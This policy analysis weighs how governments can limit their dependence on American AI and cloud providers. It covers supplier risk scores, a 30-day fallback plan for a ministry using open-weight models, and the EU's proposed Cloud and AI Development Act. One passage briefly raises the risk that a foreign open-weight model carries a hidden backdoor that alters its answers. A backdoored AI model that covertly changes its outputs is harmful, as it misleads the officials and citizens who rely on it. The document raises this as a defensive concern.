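**Attack by a third state.** The American cloud scores well for its monitoring and fast repairs, but can't score a 1 because of the 2023 theft. The locally run version should have its own login system and signing keys, so a key stolen from the American company wouldn't open it, but its staff have to check and install each update themselves, which takes time. The small provider has few staff to defend against a foreign intelligence service. In August 2023 criminals encrypted the servers and backups of CloudNordic, a small Danish host, and most of its customers lost everything they kept there. That is only one case, and a very good small provider might score a 3.

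**American access.** The American cloud would have to obey a valid order, and customer-held keys wouldn't protect records while they are in use. A local firm with no American owner or business is much harder for an American court to reach. The local firm still scores 2 because the American company writes the software and might have remote access for support. The ministry also needs to check who actually runs the service, because it can sign a contract with a French company and still have its data held by Microsoft. Microsoft told a 2026 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, that it leaves French public tenders to resellers and other partners.

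**Outage.** A large cloud can move the service to another building when one fails. The local firm has fewer buildings, and a small provider may have only one and no spare AI chips. Keeping data in the country doesn't guarantee good backups. In September 2025 a fire in a South Korean government datacentre disabled hundreds of public systems and destroyed civil servants' files that existed nowhere else. The scores leave out the risk of an American order to stop the service, which would affect the large cloud most.

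If a ministry gives attacks by a third state three times the weight of the other risks, the totals are 12 for the American cloud, 11 for the locally run version and 17 for the small provider. If it gives American access the triple weight instead, the totals are 16 for the American cloud and 11 for each of the other two.

In the first case, the locally run version keeps its narrow lead only if its staff install security updates promptly. If they are slow, its score for third-state attack rises to 3 and its total to 14, and the American cloud becomes the better choice. Before it signs, the ministry can check this by asking how long the firm took to install each of the last ten urgent fixes after the American company released them.

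A government that uses American technology should also ask how it could stop using it. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud. A parliamentary inquiry in 2026 called the platform a failure on every front, and Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that the move away from Microsoft has only recently begun.

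## What can a government do about its dependence?

Few governments could stop using American AI technology within the next few years, but all can limit the harm from losing access to it. The table lists their options from cheapest to most expensive, with rough estimates of cost and time for a medium-sized country.

| Option | Failure it covers | Cost | Time | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
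| List what each service depends on | Surprise at what stops working | A few staff | Months | The dependence itself |
| Plan and rehearse a loss of access | Confusion in the first days | Staff time | Months | Services with no substitute |
| Contract terms and treaties | Withdrawal without notice | Negotiators and concessions | One to several years | An order that overrides the promise |
| Open-weight models on domestic machines | Loss of a hosted model | A few million dollars per service | Three months to a year | American chips and their updates |
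| Several suppliers | Failure of one company | Perhaps a tenth to a third more | A year or more | An order to every American company |
| Local providers for sensitive work | American access to data, or loss of an American cloud | Migration and often higher prices | Two to four years | American chips |
| Capacity shared with other countries | A local outage or attack | Tens of millions of dollars, plus spare machines | Several years | A crisis that hits every member at once |
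| A domestic AI stack | Any American cut-off | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than ten years | Foreign materials, and spies |

### Finding out what would stop

After the American order of June 2026, some companies had to search their systems to find out where they used Fable 5. A government can do that search in advance by recording, for each important service, which model it uses, whose cloud it runs on and who installs the updates.

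A government should also record how its staff log in. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers could still lose access to it if an American company closed the accounts its staff log in with.

The ministry can then turn off its American model for a morning without warning, and later for a whole day. Staff who are supposed to take over may no longer know how to do the work by hand, and a rehearsal is the easiest way to find out.

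### What a supplier can promise

A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it ends a service, to return data in a usable format, and to let the customer keep running software it has already installed. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers some of these rights by law. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

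These rights help with an orderly departure. They would have done little in June, when American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. These promises are useful, but a company may still obey an order it disagrees with, as Anthropic did on the same evening it received its order.

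Only the US government can promise not to issue such an order. A treaty might guarantee 90 days' notice or exempt hospitals and utilities. The United States would want something in return and could still break the treaty, though other allies with similar treaties would then trust theirs less.

### Thirty days without the American model

Suppose a social security ministry uses an American company's model to sort 100,000 letters a day and draft replies for staff to approve. If the model goes offline, the ministry wants to be able to keep the service running for 30 days, which is longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

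Its fallback is an open-weight model on its own servers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per letter, including its reasoning, and a server with eight chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, one server could handle 36,000 letters in a ten-hour day. Real speeds vary a lot, so the ministry would have to measure its own. Three servers could manage the normal load, and a fourth would cover a breakdown. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 per chip, the 32 chips would cost about $1.3 million, and the rest of the equipment and its installation might double that.

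The ministry would need several other things in place before the cut-off:

- a copy of the weights on its own storage, with a licence that allows this use
- instructions and tests written for the fallback model, because instructions that work well with one model may fail with another
- up-to-date copies of its case files outside the American cloud
- a login system that doesn't depend on the same supplier
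- engineers who can run the servers, and caseworkers who can check more of the results.

It could also send 5 per cent of its letters through the fallback every day. This would put the chips to some use and reveal faults early.

The ministry would give up some accuracy. The best open-weight models have been less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but they are very large. Kimi K3 would fit on eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at 4 bits per weight, but it might be too slow, so the ministry would probably choose a smaller model. For a month, it might also drop the hardest tasks, such as summarising long case histories.

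Suppose the American model misdirects 2 per cent of letters and the fallback 5 per cent. The fallback would then misdirect 3,000 more letters a day, or 90,000 over the month. Staff could catch many of these mistakes by checking the 10,000 letters a day with the lowest confidence scores from the fallback. At three minutes a letter, this would take 500 hours a day, or about 70 people working seven-hour days.

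The ministry may therefore run short of staff before chips. A two-day switch would leave a backlog of 200,000 letters, which four servers running day and night could clear in less than a day. Checking a tenth of those letters would take staff another 1,000 hours.

The fallback runs on American chips, but that hardly matters for 30 days. After that, missing security updates would become more of a problem, and the ministry would need a permanent replacement.

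Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the ministry ran one on a disconnected server, the model couldn't send letters to anyone, but a hidden backdoor could still change its answers. The ministry could choose a French or American open-weight model instead, although an American developer could stop publishing new ones.

### Does a second supplier help?

Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance a year of a serious failure of its own, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the US government cuts off access to all American suppliers. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that suppliers' own failures are independent of one another.

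| Suppliers | Annual chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| One American | About 6% |
| Two American | About 1.25% |
| One American and one European | About 0.3% |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from having a second supplier, and a smaller part from that supplier's nationality. A government that thought an American cut-off more likely than a company's own failure would conclude that nationality matters more.

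A second supplier also makes the ministry's data harder to protect, because staff have to secure two systems and a spy only has to break into one of them.

### The EU's proposed law

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would require public bodies to adopt some of these options. Its main tool is a scale of four "Union assurance levels", which rate how well a cloud service resists foreign control.

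Each EU government would have a year from the law's entry into force to carry out a sovereignty risk assessment, and would repeat it at least every two years. Officials would identify public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, health, defence and policing. They would consider how sensitive the data is, what harm would follow if a foreign government read it, and what would happen if the service stopped. They would then assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need only level 1.

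Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* notes that national governments remain responsible for the assessments. But the draft lets the Commission set a different level if it finds a government's choice inadequate. A public body required to change provider would have at most 12 months.

Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains what each level requires. A service must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

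| Level | Main requirements | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU, and no duty to tell a foreign government about unexploited software flaws | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU, a European security certificate, and safeguards against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, or in a country the Commission has recognised | Only if the Commission recognised the United States |
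| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of the design and development of its software | No |

Providers could assess themselves for level 1. For the other levels they would pay an independent auditor, who would review the result every year. A national authority would then decide, and authorities in other EU countries could object.

Public bodies could avoid the rules if no recognised service met their needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory.

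### How far could American companies still compete?

American companies could keep most of their private customers, and level 1 would let them serve much of the public sector. The effect of level 2 is harder to predict. An American provider would have to show that it had shielded its European service from American sanctions and trade controls, but Microsoft has testified that it can't guarantee that French data will be kept from American authorities. A strict auditor might reject every American company, while a lenient one might accept a European subsidiary with local staff and good legal advice.

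For level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country only if its government had no power to make a provider disrupt its service or to block the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The country would also need adequate data protection and a market open to European cloud companies. The United States seems very unlikely to qualify after the June order. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, which the Commission consulted on the plans, may have a better chance.

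Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to award points for a bidder's contribution to European technology. The draft's suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech. An American company that scored zero on this part could still beat a European rival that scored 15 if it led by more than 15 points on the other 105.

### Tripling datacentre capacity

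The Commission also wants to triple the EU's datacentre capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. The financial statement attached to the proposal sets an earlier deadline of 2030 for the same target.

Governments would designate "acceleration zones", where they would approve much of the planning in advance and decide on the remaining permits within 12 months. The Commission could also give special status to "strategic projects" that meet two of five criteria. One criterion is using chips or servers designed or made in the EU, whatever the company's nationality.

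New datacentres in Europe would not necessarily be European-owned. The draft requires fair access to the zones, so an American hyperscaler could build there too. Connect Europe (2026), the lobby group for large telecoms companies, warns that a few very large companies could crowd out smaller ones. It wants a cloud industry "led by European electronic communications network and service providers", which are the companies it represents.

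The Act itself provides very little money. The Commission expects to spend about €35 million on running it from 2028 to 2034, plus €54 million that it would recover in fees. Companies and governments would have to pay for the datacentres, and public bodies would have to pay to move their data. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's work, asked the Commission to include migration costs in its summary of costs and benefits.

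### Too weak, or too demanding?

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, which Irion (2026) wrote with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, predicts that the law will preserve the status quo. About 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1 because they don't meet the test of preserving public order. Level 2 would allow "sovereign" products based on American clouds. The assessments also exclude hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on NVIDIA's chips.

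Irion recommends dropping the public-order test, counting critical hardware, and making it normal to use several suppliers. She also wants independent national authorities to oversee the system jointly, because the Commission may face pressure from other governments. That concern is reasonable, since a future Commission could recognise the United States at level 3 as part of a trade deal.

The opposite criticism is that the law would shut out good suppliers before Europe has enough of its own. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents this view on behalf of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Those companies would lose business under the law, but Europe does have a shortage of its own suppliers. European providers have only 15 per cent of the EU cloud market, and the European security certificate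 that level 2 requires doesn't exist yet.

A rough calculation suggests that both criticisms could be right. Suppose public bodies buy 20 per cent of Europe's cloud services, an invented figure, and that the 30 per cent of activities above level 1 account for 30 per cent of that spending. Those activities would then make up 6 per cent of the market. If all of this work moved from foreign to European providers, the European providers would have to grow by 40 per cent, perhaps within a year or two. Yet their market share would rise only from 15 to 21 per cent, well below the 29 per cent they had in 2017.

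The exceptions would prevent the worst shortages, but they would also weaken the law, because a ministry that wanted to keep its American provider could argue that no European service met its needs. The Act would have to close that loophole gradually as European suppliers grew.

### Parliament and Council

The proposal was still some way from becoming law in early December 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still had to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, while most of those who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

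The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act have drafted amendments, which Cattan (2026) welcomes in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*. The Commission wanted its regional support centres to promote AI under an "AI first" principle. The amendments would limit that promotion to cases where AI is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate". Public bodies would have to justify buying closed software, and private companies would face more duties to keep their services running.

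The Council has drafted two sets of amendments under Ireland's presidency but hasn't published them. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, which is only a guess, the first risk assessments would be due at the end of 2028, and the last public bodies might finish moving at the end of 2029. Ministries that worry about another order like the one in June need a fallback long before then.

### Sharing machines, or building everything

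The Act would also create a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could rent spare computing power to one another at cost. They could share only machines they owned and ran themselves. If a fire or an attack closed a ministry's datacentre, the ministry could move its work to another member's.

Sharing capacity works best when members have emergencies at different times. An American order that cut off all of Europe would make every member need extra capacity on the same day. Governments would have to agree in advance which services would get capacity first, and buy some machines specifically for emergencies.

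A complete domestic stack would cover far more, but at enormous cost. EuroStack, a 2025 plan for European alternatives at every layer of digital technology, called for about €300 billion over ten years. Many of the companies that campaign for it would also supply it. European companies would also have to design competitive AI chips and build factories to make them, and even then the stack would rely on materials from abroad. China has gone further than anyone else towards a domestic stack, but has given up a lot of computing power to do so.

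### Britain's approach and the American offer

Britain is trying to attract American investment and to build some capacity of its own. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment, most of it from Microsoft. Earlier that year the government had set aside about £2 billion for its AI plans, including up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies.

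American money brings datacentres and jobs much sooner than the British government could afford to. But it doesn't guarantee access to American models; Washington refused Britain an exemption in June. The investment can also give Washington something to bargain with. In December 2025 the United States paused the technology agreement it had signed during the visit, because of trade disputes.

Britain's publicly funded machines would be a better backup. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 NVIDIA chips and cost about £225 million. At 32 chips per service, it could in theory run about 170 fallbacks like the social security ministry's. Researchers would lose their computer for the month, and the government would have to prepare each service in advance. Still, this would be much cheaper than buying a separate set of machines for every ministry.

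The United States is offering its allies a more complete set of AI technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare. The government can then support the sale with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

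A package like this could suit a country with few engineers, because one group of suppliers makes all the parts work together. But a single order from the American government could cut off every layer. A buyer should ask to run the system with its own staff, keep copies of the software and be able to replace the model. An American government loan might offer some protection, because the government would be less likely to get its money back if it shut the datacentre down.

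### Managed dependence or domestic suppliers?

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, argues that almost no country can control every layer of AI. It wants governments to accept some dependence and manage it by keeping control where it matters most and building strengths that other countries need. A government that insisted on domestic technology at every layer would give its hospitals and companies worse tools.

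The institute's biggest donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who has given or pledged hundreds of millions of dollars. Oracle sells cloud services to governments, including the service that Abu Dhabi calls sovereign. The institute's argument may still be right, but its advice to keep buying foreign technology would benefit its donor.

Suppose, for illustration, that American technology is worth €100 million a year more to a country than the domestic alternative, and that a sudden cut-off would cost €1 billion. The American technology is then the better choice if the chance of a cut-off is below 10 per cent a year. If a good fallback reduced the damage to €200 million, the break-even point would rise to 50 per cent. Managed dependence therefore makes much more sense once a government has paid for a fallback.

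Supporters of domestic suppliers can reply that this calculation leaves out threats. Washington could win concessions from a dependent country just by hinting at a cut-off. Buying from local companies also helps them grow and improve, so the next government has more choice.

Many of these supporters also have a commercial interest. MLex's *European cloud providers push EU to focus on tech sovereignty, resilience* reports that the heads of 24 European cloud and digital companies have lobbied for the Act to put sovereignty first. Bitkom, a German industry association with both European and American members, takes a middle position in *Cloud & AI Development Act*. The association supports the four levels but wants them to stay open to trusted partners.

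### When independence competes with security

A domestic datacentre needs guards, monitoring and engineers who can keep out foreign spies. If a government spends its whole budget on the building and chips, China may be able to get into the site easily, even though Washington can't switch it off.

A government with $200 million could spend it all on a domestic cloud of 2,500 chips, assuming the other equipment cost as much as the chips. It could instead spend $77 million on fallbacks for 30 essential services, at about $2.6 million each, and still have enough to employ 100 security specialists for five years at $200,000 a year each. The second plan would protect the country better against both a month-long cut-off and ordinary hacking, though it would not create a national cloud industry.

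The choice of model also affects how much security a government needs. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, so a ministry that uses one only has to protect its data and keep the service working properly. A country that trains its own leading model has weights that foreign states would want to steal, and may need protection close to SL5.

The EU's proposal does little to protect new datacentres from state attack. None of the five criteria for strategic projects requires such protection, and the 12-month limit on permits rewards speed. The Commission could add a security criterion at little cost now, while companies are still designing the buildings.

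Some spending helps with both state attacks and dependence on American technology. Backups on domestic machines, encrypted with keys that only the government holds, are useful after an American order, a Russian hack or a fire. RAND's design for an isolated site that only runs finished models would suit an open-weight model used for a country's most sensitive work. No foreign company could switch that model off remotely, and spies would find it much harder to reach than an ordinary cloud service.
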